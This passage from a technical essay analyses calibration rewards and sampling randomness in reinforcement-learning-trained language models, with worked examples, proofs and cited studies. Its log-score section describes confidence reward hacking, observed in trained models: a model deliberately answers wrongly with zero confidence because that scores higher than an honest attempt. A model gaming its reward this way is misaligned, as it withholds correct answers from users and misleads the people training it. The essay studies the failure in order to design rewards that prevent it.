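where $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reduced ECE in their tests. But the formula is linear in $s$, so the best statement is 1 if the model expects an above-average reward and 0 if it expects a below-average one. A reward that makes an honest 0.7 the best statement has to use a proper scoring rule.

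### Whose prediction is a repaired number?

Critics of this view can object that a recalibrated probability is the prediction of whoever recalibrated it, rather than the model's. That person used the correct answers to work out how often the model was right, then replaced its probabilities with better ones.

This objection is mostly wrong when the correction is a single temperature. In the earlier example, confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 on ten questions had to become 0.80 and 0.20. The repairer supplied the new values, but the model sorted the questions into the two groups. If someone shuffled the model's confidences among the questions before fitting the correction, the best correction would give every question about the same confidence. Even when Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o with another company's base model, that model affected only the temperature, and all the differences in confidence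 between questions still came from GPT-4o.

The objection is stronger for more flexible corrections. A large enough network that reads hidden states could itself learn to predict whether answers are correct, and fine-tuning changes the model that makes the prediction. Corrections can be tested on data whose answers were not used to fit them. Adaptive temperature scaling mostly passed such a test, and so did the fine-tuning by Xiao and colleagues. Their single temperature for Olmo 2 transferred poorly, removing more than half of the error on the original datasets but only an eighth on ARC-Challenge.

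The objection is right about the overall level of confidence. A probability of 0.95 doesn't show whether it should be corrected to 0.80 or 0.60, so that information has to come from labelled answers or the base model. The corrected probability therefore depends on both the model and the correction, and one can trust it only on questions similar to those used to fit or test the correction.

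## The view that scoring-rule rewards can make outputs predictive again

Proponents of a fifth view would add a proper scoring rule to the reward instead of correcting the model's confidence after training. Part of the model's output would then be trained as a prediction again, even though the method is still reinforcement learning.

This is compatible with the linearity argument, because a response can include a probability. If a policy can write either "A, 60%" or "A, 100%", the best policy still always writes the one with the higher expected reward, but a scoring rule can give "A, 60%" the higher expected reward.

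### One reward for the answer and the confidence

In the method of Damani and colleagues, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about the question, writes an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

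$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Damani and colleagues prove two properties of this reward that follow from the last expression. For any answer, the penalty $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$, so the best confidence to report is the answer's true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

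The table shows what different responses earn in the running example, where A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| A | 1 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0 | 0 |

Under an ordinary correctness reward, the first two rows would both earn 0.6.

An answer that the model has already written is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues point out that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which it is. In the running example, $p$ is how often A is right among questions that the model cannot tell apart.

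Better reasoning can change which questions those are. Suppose the model can now separate the questions into two equal groups, with A right 90% of the time in one and 30% in the other. Even if it answers A in both groups, reporting 0.9 and 0.3 earns an average of (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45, against 0.36 for reporting 0.6 every time. Both ways of reporting are calibrated, but the one with the higher reward also ranks the answers by how likely they are to be right.

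The confidence is an estimate of the probability that the checker will accept the answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. If answer A has a 0.6 probability of being right, and the checker rejects a tenth of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the best confidence for A is 0.54.

The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model writes "A, 100%" ten times as often as "A, 60%", but "A, 60%" earns 0.16 more reward on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies those ten-to-one odds by $e^{-1.6}$, or about 0.20, so it still writes the overconfident response about twice as often as the calibrated one.

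### How a log score can reward wrong answers

The correctness term is necessary because the model chooses the answer it then assesses. With the Brier score alone, an honest report earns $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 for A, −0.21 for B and −0.09 for C. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, more than any of these. Adding 1 for a right answer reverses this order.

With a log score it is not enough. If a right answer earns $1 + \log q$ and a wrong one earns $\log(1-q)$, an honest report has an expected reward of

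$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

For A, this is 0.60 − 0.67, or about −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so the model does better by giving up on the question. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate that giving up scores higher whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below about 0.648. They call this behavior confidence reward hacking and have observed it in trained models.

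The stated confidence is perfectly calibrated in this failure, since the model reports 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A proper scoring rule ensures that honest confidence earns the best expected score for whichever answer the model gives, but it does not ensure that giving a good answer earns the best score.

We can find the condition for that by writing $f(q)$ for the reward of a right answer and $g(q)$ for that of a wrong one. Honest reporting earns $V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$. At the honest report, a tiny change in $q$ has no first-order effect on the expected reward, so only the direct effect of $p$ remains:

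$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

An answer that is more likely to be right therefore has a higher expected reward, as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Under RLCR, the difference is $2q$, which is never negative. Under the log score, it is $1 + \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is negative for every confidence below 0.27 and falls without limit as $q$ approaches 0. Damani and colleagues extend their theorem to any proper scoring rule for which this difference is bounded, provided that the reward for correctness is large enough to outweigh it.

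The weights matter for the Brier score too. If the squared gap has a weight of 2, an honest report on an answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. Giving up then has a higher expected reward on every question whose best answer has less than a 0.5 chance of being correct. Tan and colleagues show that the Brier term is safe only up to a weight of 1.

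Reducing the weight of a log score and limiting the confidence $q$ can make the score safe. With a weight of $1/\log 202$, or about 0.19, a right answer gets more reward than a wrong one at the same confidence whenever that confidence is above 1/203. Without a limit on $q$, the model would still get more reward by giving up on questions where its best answer has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues suggest removing this incentive by restricting $q$ to between 1/203 and 202/203.

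### The full set of safe rewards

Tan and colleagues characterize every pair of smooth reward functions that encourages both honest reports and good answers. The slopes of the two functions must have the form

$$f'(q) = (1-q)\,s(q), \qquad g'(q) = -q\,s(q), \qquad s(q) \ge 0$$

and a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. The slopes make honesty optimal, because $p f'(q) + (1-p) g'(q)$ equals $(p-q)\,s(q)$, which is positive below $q = p$ and negative above it. They also make $f - g$ grow at the rate $s(q)$, so it is enough to check this difference at the lowest confidence.

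RLCR has $s(q) = 2$ everywhere. An ordinary correctness reward has $s(q) = 0$, which satisfies the conditions only weakly. It never rewards a wrong answer, but the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

The same family of rewards can be interpreted as bets. Tan and colleagues start from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ for a threshold $t$. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and answering A in the running example earns 0.2 on average. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and answering A loses 0.6 on average.

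Suppose the model states a confidence $q$, which commits it to answering at every threshold below $q$ and abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaging the quiz score over thresholds, with weight $2(1-t)$ on each, gives exactly the RLCR reward. On this interpretation, a stated confidence of 0.6 is the threshold above which the model stops accepting bets on its answer.

All the strictly safe rewards have the same optimum, but they penalize errors in confidence differently, which matters because real training stops short of the optimum. Under RLCR, the expected reward falls by $(q-p)^2$ whether the confidence is too high or too low. One of the alternatives gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.8 instead of 0.6 lowers this expected reward by 0.077, while stating 0.4 lowers it by only 0.038. Developers who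 worry more about overconfidence might therefore prefer the second reward.

### Designs in which the model is scored only on its forecast

A log score is safe if the model cannot improve its score by changing the answer. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), achieves this by separating the answer from the confidence estimate. During training, the model first answers the question, and the software treats that answer as fixed input. The model then writes its confidence as an integer from 0 to 10, and only this second step earns a reward. The reward is $\log q$ if the answer was right and $\log(1-q)$ if it was wrong, where $q$ is the integer divided by 10.

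If the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, a confidence of 6 gets an average reward of −0.67 and a confidence of 9 gets −0.98. A confidence of 10 would get an infinite penalty if the answer were wrong, so the software treats extreme values as slightly less extreme. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prove that, apart from this adjustment, the best policy is perfectly calibrated.

Damani and colleagues object that rewarding calibration alone can harm accuracy, because it might train a model to give wrong answers. This objection applies to designs that train the answer and confidence together, but applies less to *Rewarding Doubt*, which gives the answer tokens no reward. Training could still change the answers as a side effect, because the same network writes both parts. The design also provides no way to train the model to give better answers.

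The problem doesn't arise with forecasting questions, because the question already specifies the event. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reads about a future event, writes one probability, and receives the negative Brier score as its reward once the outcome is known. The model doesn't choose an answer, so the reward doesn't need a separate term for correctness.

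### A reward that contains the policy's own probability

In all these designs, the forecast is a number that the model writes. A different reward turns the sampling probabilities themselves into forecasts. It suits typed decision models, which give a probability to each option in a declared list and write no text. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe it for a choice among options with probabilities $p_a$. The software samples an option $a$ and pays

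$$r_a = c_a - p_a$$

where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. A right option that the policy considered unlikely earns almost 1, while a right option with a probability of 0.98 earns only 0.02. A wrong option costs more the more probable it was.

Policy-gradient training changes the network's weights in the direction of the reward times the gradient of $\log p_a$. Averaged over the sampled options, this direction is

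$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[(c_a-p_a)\,\nabla\log p_a\big] = \sum_a p_a\,(c_a-p_a)\,\frac{\nabla p_a}{p_a}$$

$$= \sum_a (c_a-p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\sum_a (p_a-c_a)^2$$

The last sum is the Brier score of the whole distribution. The average update is therefore half the update from minimizing the Brier score directly. Antunes and colleagues credit this observation to the creator of eve-rlcd, an open decision model.

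Suppose a policy in the running example has reached probabilities of 0.8 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C. Sampling A gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, while B gives 0.15 and C gives 0.05. Training therefore lowers the probability of A and raises the other two. At 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, every option has an average reward of zero, so the average update is also zero.

Wagner and Abend observe that a reward scores a single output, not a distribution. A scoring-rule reward is still given for one sampled option, but it gets around this limitation because its size depends on the probability the policy gave that option.

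Because of that dependence, the training also does not maximize expected reward in the usual sense. The derivation treats $r_a$ as fixed at each update, although it changes as the policy changes. If a developer instead differentiated the expected reward $\sum_a p_a(c_a - p_a)$ in full, the optimum in the running example would be about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. These probabilities are too even because the expected reward penalizes concentration twice as strongly as the Brier score does.

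The probabilities also have to add up to 1, so they can match each option's chance of being right only if exactly one option is right. If A, B and C were right 6%, 3% and 1% of the time, training would lead to probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. Antunes and colleagues include a "none of these" option, which would receive the remaining 0.90 and leave 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 for A, B and C.

### A written forecast or a forecasting policy

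The two kinds of reward lead to very different models. The table gives the best policy under each in the running example.

| | RLCR | Reward of $c_a - p_a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering A | 1 | 0.6 |
| Stated confidence in A | 0.6 | none |
| Accuracy with sampled answers | 60% | 46% |

Under RLCR, the token probabilities are still those of a policy. The best policy always answers A and always writes "0.6" after it, so the answer-token probability and the answer share are both 1. The only prediction is the number in the text. The probability of writing that number isn't trained to predict anything either. For example, if the chance of being right were 0.65 and the model could write only 0.6 or 0.7, both numbers would earn the same reward on average, so any split of probability between them would be optimal.

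With the other reward, the policy's probabilities are the forecast, so anyone who can see them doesn't need the model to write extra text. This helps when speed matters. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* focuses on the probability of the final decision token because asking a model to state its confidence is costly and often impractical in large or fast applications.

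However, sampling from a forecast produces worse answers than always choosing the most probable option. For a short list of options, software can restore the 60% accuracy by reading all the probabilities and choosing the option with the highest. For open-ended answers that follow long reasoning, nobody can list all the possibilities, and finding the most probable answer takes many samples. RLCR needs only one response, but it gives a confidence estimate only for the answer in that response.

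In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) reduce this limitation by training a model to write several distinct answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. When only one answer can be right, the training also requires the confidences to add up to at most 1. In the running example, the best response listing three answers would give A 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. The model could write this response with probability 1, so a policy without randomness can still report a whole distribution. When several answers can be right at once, the confidences are separate forecasts and may add up to more than 1.

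### When supervised learning would do the same job

A sceptic could call all of this roundabout supervised learning, because a proper scoring rule is a loss function and the correctness of an answer is a label. Developers could collect a model's answers, mark them right or wrong, and train a classifier with log loss to predict the marks. Damani and colleagues trained such classifiers for comparison.

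Bani-Harouni and colleagues reply that nobody can observe the true chance that an answer is right, so supervised training has to construct an artificial target, such as the share of right answers among many samples. This is true if the model is trained to copy a given number, but log loss needs only a label of right or wrong for each answer, because the expected loss is lowest when the model's stated probability equals the true chance.

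Even training a model to write its confidence does not always require reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model chooses among 11 integers after its answer is fixed. Training could instead multiply each integer's probability by the score it would earn, add the results, and adjust the network to increase that total directly. This would have the same optimum but avoid the noise of sampling one integer at a time.

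For typed decisions, Antunes and colleagues accept the sceptic's conclusion and minimize scoring rules directly when they know the right option. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) also minimizes a scoring rule directly, using the sum of log loss and the Brier score. Log loss causes no trouble here because the model cannot switch to an easier target. It penalizes a confident error heavily, while the Brier term is bounded.

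Using a policy gradient where direct training would work can also introduce errors. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) analyses a recipe that adds random noise to a model's logits four times, scores each resulting distribution and moves the logits towards the noise that scored above average. That average includes the score being compared, which shrinks the expected update by a quarter. The recipe also divides by the spread of the scores, which makes the update grow as training reduces the noise. Deka removes both distortions by comparing each score with the average of the other three and omitting the division. In his experiments, this correction recovered most of the accuracy that the original recipe lost relative to log loss.

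Reinforcement learning is still useful when developers see only the outcome of the option the model chose. In the main example of Antunes and colleagues, a public legal office has to send each court communication to one of its units. If the chosen unit is wrong, the office does not learn which unit would have been right. It therefore cannot compute the Brier score of the whole distribution, but it can still give the model a reward of $c_a - p_a$ for the chosen unit.

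The other case is when the model reasons before it reports a confidence. The quality of that confidence depends on hundreds of earlier tokens, and no label shows which tokens the model should have written. It is also impossible to add up the score over every possible chain of reasoning, so RLCR samples some chains and reinforces those that lead to better answers and more accurate confidence. RLCR scores the model's current answers, whereas a classifier trained on old answers can become outdated as the model improves.

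Whether training encourages informative reasoning depends on the reward. Under RLCR, reasoning that separated the questions into groups with chances of 0.9 and 0.3 raised the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.45. The reward $c_a - p_a$ would not encourage a model to reason this way before choosing an option, because once its option probabilities are calibrated, the expected reward is zero however informative the reasoning is. A developer would have to reward the reasoning separately, for instance with the Brier score of the final distribution.

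## Whether a policy's randomness measures uncertainty

A trained model that answers A in 70 of 100 samples is not necessarily 70% sure of A. A model that was 70% sure and simply maximized its reward for correct answers would answer A every time, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities it gives to each answer. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, makes the general point that randomizing never has a higher expected value than the best single option, and matches it only when all the options in the mixture are tied for best.

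So if a model gives an answer 70% of the time, that share must have some other cause. The argument assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world, that its choice does not affect which state is true, and that it has enough memory to carry out any plan. Randomness can arise when one of these assumptions fails, or it can come from the training objective or the sampling software.

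### A bonus for staying random

Many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being unpredictable. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the bonus, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the action's reward. This is the same as the best policy under a KL penalty with the same weight when the reference model gives every action the same probability.

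Suppose two answers have average rewards of 1 and 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The odds between them are $e^{(1-0.9)/0.1}$, or about 2.7 to 1, so the policy gives the first answer 73% of the time and the second 27%, even though the first is always right and the second is right 90% of the time. Two answers that were right 20% and 10% of the time would produce the same split, because it depends only on the difference in average reward divided by $\alpha$.

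The policy's randomness also depends on the units of the reward. If the developer gave 10 points for a right answer instead of 1 and kept the same $\alpha$, the 73% would become 99.995%. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that adjusts the entropy weight automatically to avoid this problem. Many implementations adjust the weight until the policy reaches a chosen level of entropy, so the developer sets the average randomness directly.

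No single value of $\alpha$ makes the policy match the chances in the running example. Matching the odds of A to B would require an $\alpha$ of 0.43, and matching the odds of B to C would require an $\alpha$ of 0.18.

### Randomness from training and sampling

Training by reward needs some randomness because a response the model never samples cannot earn a reward. Icard compares this exploration to ordering in a restaurant. Trying an unfamiliar dish may be worth a disappointing meal if you will come back many times, but on your last visit it makes sense to order what you expect to like best. A deployed model whose weights no longer change is in effect on its last visit, so the need for exploration during training is no reason to want randomness in the finished policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that many researchers train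 with an entropy bonus and then remove the randomness from the policy when they evaluate it.

A policy can also be random because answers tie for reward. If the checker accepts both A and B, every split of probability between them earns the same expected reward, so a 70% share for A may come from chance in the training run or be left over from the base model. This split could occur even without any uncertainty about whether both answers are acceptable.

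Unfinished training can also produce a probability of 0.7, because the policy in the running example passes through 0.7 as it moves from 0.6 towards 1.

The sampling software can also change the share. If a model answers immediately and has only two possible answers, a share of about 70% could come from a model probability of 0.60 sampled at temperature 0.5, or from a probability of 0.84 sampled at temperature 2.

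### Opponents and changed rewards

An opponent can exploit a predictable player. In a penalty kick, one of Icard's examples, the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the kicker shoots, and the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive to the other side. If the two sides are equivalent, the game has one equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In this equilibrium, both players choose each side half of the time.

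When scoring chances differ between the two sides, the probability that a kicker shoots left can differ from the probability he gives to the goalkeeper diving left. Suppose a shot to the left never scores if the goalkeeper dives left and scores 80% of the time if he dives right. A shot to the right always scores if he dives left and scores 60% of the time if he dives right. In equilibrium, the kicker shoots left one third of the time and the goalkeeper dives left one sixth of the time. The kicker is uncertain about the dive, so his uncertainty is measured by the one sixth. He shoots left one third of the time only so that the goalkeeper can't gain by favouring a side.

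Icard notes that even in a game against an opponent, a player who has assigned probabilities to the opponent's moves does not need to randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, if you think that rock is slightly more likely than the other two moves, and that those two are equally likely, your best strategy is to play paper every time. A language model could learn to randomize by playing against other models, but a program that checks mathematics answers doesn't adapt to how often the model gives each answer, so it doesn't create the same incentive to randomize.

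Randomness can also protect a policy against changes in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the objective with an entropy bonus equals the worst-case reward against a particular adversary. With $\alpha = 1$, this adversary chooses a distribution $q$ over the actions and adds $-\log q(a)$ to the reward for each action $a$.

In the paper's example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. A policy that always takes the first is guaranteed only 2, because the adversary can set $q$ to 1 for that action and add nothing. The best policy takes the first action 73% of the time. The adversary's best reply is to set $q$ to the policy's probabilities, which adds 0.31 to the first reward and 1.31 to the second. Both actions are then worth 2.31, so the policy is guaranteed 2.31. The policy randomizes to guard against an imaginary adversary, even though the agent is certain of the original rewards.

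Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the proof to changes in how the environment behaves. They trained policies to push an object to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained without the entropy bonus always used one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with the bonus used many routes and often got around it. There were no obstacles during training, so how often the policy took each route could not have been an estimate of where the obstacle would be. Their analysis and experiments show that this robustness requires a fairly large entropy weight, so robustness is a weak explanation for the randomness of language models trained with a very small penalty.

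### Situations that the agent cannot tell apart

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studies agents that choose actions using only what they currently observe. In one example, two states look identical to the agent, but action A is right in one and action B is right in the other. The agent earns $R$ and moves to the other state if it chooses the right action; otherwise it loses $R$ and stays where it is.

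An agent that always chooses A earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every step. Choosing A and B with equal probability earns zero on average, and its advantage over always choosing A can be made arbitrarily large by increasing $R$. The randomness partly makes up for the agent's lack of memory. An agent that could remember its last action would alternate between A and B, so it would lose $R$ at most once and then earn $R$ at every step.

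In this symmetrical example, 50% is also the chance of being in each state. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a case in which the numbers differ. A driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home. He can't tell the exits apart and won't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and passing both 1.

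If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, deciding afresh each time. His expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25. Tossing one coin before the trip, to decide between always leaving and always continuing, gives only 0.5, so the benefit comes from randomizing separately at each exit.

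The only event with a chance of 2/3 is that the driver reaches the second exit, and his plan creates that chance. When he arrives at an exit, the chance that it is the first is $1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6$, because he always meets the first exit and meets the second two thirds of the time. Continuing is the right move only at the first exit, so the chance that he should continue is also 0.6, but he continues with probability 2/3. If passing both exits were worth 0 instead of 1, the best $p$ would fall to 1/2 and the chance of being at the first exit would rise to 2/3.

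Piccione and Rubinstein find a paradox in this example. They calculate that if the driver reconsiders at an exit, using his belief of 0.6, he should continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, although he has learned nothing unexpected. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply, accepts that the considerations when planning differ from those at an exit, but denies that there is any inconsistency. The dispute is about which plan the driver should follow at the exit, and neither probability of continuing equals his belief of 0.6.

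Icard shows that limited memory can make randomness useful even to an agent whose only goal is to find the truth. A coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at the start, and the agent can remember only its current guess. The best agent without randomness guesses 99% until it first sees tails, then guesses 90% forever. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance after 500. A random agent also switches to 90% after tails, but it has a 3% chance of switching back each time it later sees heads. After the first few dozen tosses, it is right at least 77% of the time. The 3% chance helps the agent make good use of its tiny memory, but it is far from the probability of either hypothesis.

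In his stop-sign example, a driver passes 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance of a police patrol. A ticket costs 20, and stopping $K$ times costs $1.1^K$ in wear on the car. With memory, the best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs. Without memory, skipping each sign with probability 0.1 is better than always stopping or always skipping. That 0.1 equals the chance of a patrol only by coincidence and isn't a belief about it. If patrols were half as common and tickets twice as expensive, the expected cost of skipping would be the same, so the policy wouldn't change.

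### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a well-known method from 1933, does tie randomness to belief. The agent chooses each option with a probability equal to its belief that the option is the best. To do this, it keeps a probability distribution over each option's value, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw.

Suppose option A is known to succeed 60% of the time. Option B succeeds either 90% or 20% of the time, and the agent gives the 90% rate a probability of 0.3. Thompson sampling picks B 30% of the time, since that is the probability that B is better than A. The chance that B succeeds on the next try is different, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If the agent tries B and it fails, Bayes' rule lowers the 0.3 to 0.05, and the agent picks B with a probability of 5% until it tries B again. If B succeeds, the 0.3 rises to 0.66 instead. The randomness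 disappears as the agent learns from further tries of B which option is better.

Eysenbach and Levine mention that training with an entropy bonus can be seen as Thompson sampling, with the exponentiated reward as the agent's belief. This interpretation gives a real degree of belief only if the exponentiated rewards are probabilities that the evidence supports, which they were not in the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0.9.

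In the running example, Thompson sampling would choose each answer with the probability that it is correct, which lowers accuracy from 60% to 46%. This loss is worthwhile only if the agent learns from each result and can use what it learned later. Ordinary policy-gradient training keeps a single set of weights and does not draw from a distribution over possible values, so there is no general reason to read a trained model's answer frequencies as probabilities of being correct.

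### Several tries at the same question

A policy's randomness also reflects its uncertainty, though less directly, when the model has several tries and one success is enough. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines the pass@k reward as 1 if at least one of $k$ responses is correct and 0 otherwise. The motivation is that users often prompt a model several times and look for a good response. According to *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the measure is especially useful for difficult problems that allow many attempts.

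If an answer has a chance $p_a$ of being right and the policy gives it with probability $q_a$, the chance of at least one success is

$$\sum_a p_a\,\big[1-(1-q_a)^k\big]$$

Increasing $q_a$ raises this total at the rate $k\,p_a(1-q_a)^{k-1}$, which falls as $q_a$ grows. For $k = 2$ in the running example, the rates for A and B are equal when $0.6(1-q_A) = 0.3(1-q_B)$. If A and B share all the probability, this gives $q_A = 2/3$ and $q_B = 1/3$. The rate for C is lower than theirs at that point, so C gets no probability.

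| Tries | A | B | C | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

Always answering A would succeed 60% of the time for any number of tries. The best policies keep the answers in the right order, but A's probability falls from 1 to 0.39 while its chance of being right stays at 0.6. (With only two possible answers, the best policy for $k = 2$ would match their chances exactly.)

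*RSPO* (2025) explains why probability moves away from the leading answer. A policy that is right half of the time fails ten times in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts, so making the same answer even more likely barely improves the chance that at least one of the ten is right. Moving probability away from that answer does lower the success rate on a single try. In the running example, the best policy for two tries is right only 50% of the time on its first, compared with 60% for always answering A. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how pass@k training can also lower a model's average single-try success across questions, because it gives more weight to questions the model rarely gets right.

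Spreading probability across answers again substitutes for memory, because the model draws each sample without access to the others. A model with access to its first answer would try A and then B, and would succeed 90% of the time instead of 70%.

Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds, like a physician who tries treatments until the patient recovers. If the agent's policy stays the same between tries, the expected number of tries is $\sum_a p_a/q_a$, where $p_a$ is the chance that option $a$ is right and $q_a$ is the probability that the policy picks it. They show that the best policy makes $q_a$ proportional to the square root of $p_a$. For A, B and C, this gives probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and an average of 2.7 tries. Setting $q_a$ equal to $p_a$ takes 3 tries on average, and a policy that always picks A never succeeds if A is wrong.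 An observer who knew that the policy was optimal for this task could recover 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by squaring the policy's probabilities and rescaling them. An agent that remembered which options had failed would need 1.5 tries on average and no randomness.

A combination of pass@k rewards can make the policy match the chances exactly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes to maximize the logarithm of the success probability instead of the probability itself. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the relation to repeated tries, where $q$ is the chance that one response succeeds:

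$$\nabla \log q = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

In the running example, the average of this objective is $0.6\log q_A + 0.3\log q_B + 0.1\log q_C$, which is the negative of the expected log loss, so its optimum is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In practice, training approximates the sum, more closely with more samples per question. The first term alone is the ordinary expected reward, and stopping after three terms would move the optimum to 0.81, 0.19 and 0.

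These results assume that the model cannot distinguish the questions. If it can learn the right answer to each one, the best policy without a penalty gives that answer with probability 1 for every $k$. With a KL penalty, even a model that has learned the answer may remain random. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy for pass@k then has its usual form, except that an effective value replaces $\beta$. This value depends on the policy's own success probability $p^*$, and works out as

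$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

Suppose half of the reference model's responses to a question are right and $\beta$ is 0.1. With one try, the best policy is right 99.995% of the time. With ten tries, it is right only 53% of the time on each try, because ten tries at that rate almost always include a success and a higher rate would increase the penalty more than the reward. In both cases, the reward identifies the right answer with certainty.

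### Telling the causes apart in a language model

Changing the training or sampling should have different effects depending on the cause. Developers can run all of the tests below, but outside users can usually change only the sampling settings and the prompt.

| Possible cause | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | Sample at temperature 1 | The share changes to the model's own value |
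| Unfinished training | Continue the same training | The top answer's share rises while its accuracy stays the same |
| Entropy bonus or KL penalty | Retrain with half the weight | Differences in log-odds due to the reward double |
| A tie | Check both answers, then retrain with other random seeds | Both are right, and without a penalty the split may vary between runs |
| Hedging across tries | Retrain for a different $k$ | The share becomes more even as $k$ rises |

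If the share measures uncertainty, it should stay about the same in the last four tests as long as the model's knowledge does. It should also match accuracy, so that answers with a share of 70% are right 70% of the time. A match on one set of questions is weak evidence by itself, because a particular $\beta$ or stopping point can produce it by coincidence.

Adding a clue to the prompt gives a sharper test. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and the clue raises A's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.9. The share of samples that answer A should rise from 0.70 to 0.90 if the policy matches the chances of being right, from 0.60 to 0.75 if the policy is the best one for retrying until success, and from 0.98 to 0.9997 if it is the best one under an entropy weight of 0.1. The share rises in all three cases, so a model can become less random when it gets useful information even if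 its randomness doesn't measure uncertainty. The test has to compare how much A's share changes with how much its chance of being right changes.

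## How far training narrows the distribution, and whether prediction can be recovered

Without a penalty, a model maximizes reward by always giving a single answer, but real training stops before that point. Only measurements of trained models can show how narrow their outputs become and whether they still predict text as well as their base models. If they predict worse, training may have erased the ability, or the ability may remain in the network without showing in the outputs.

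### Prediction after RLHF

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with RLHF models built from them: Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and OLMo RLHF. It measured their perplexity on nine test sets, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news and conversations with assistants. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

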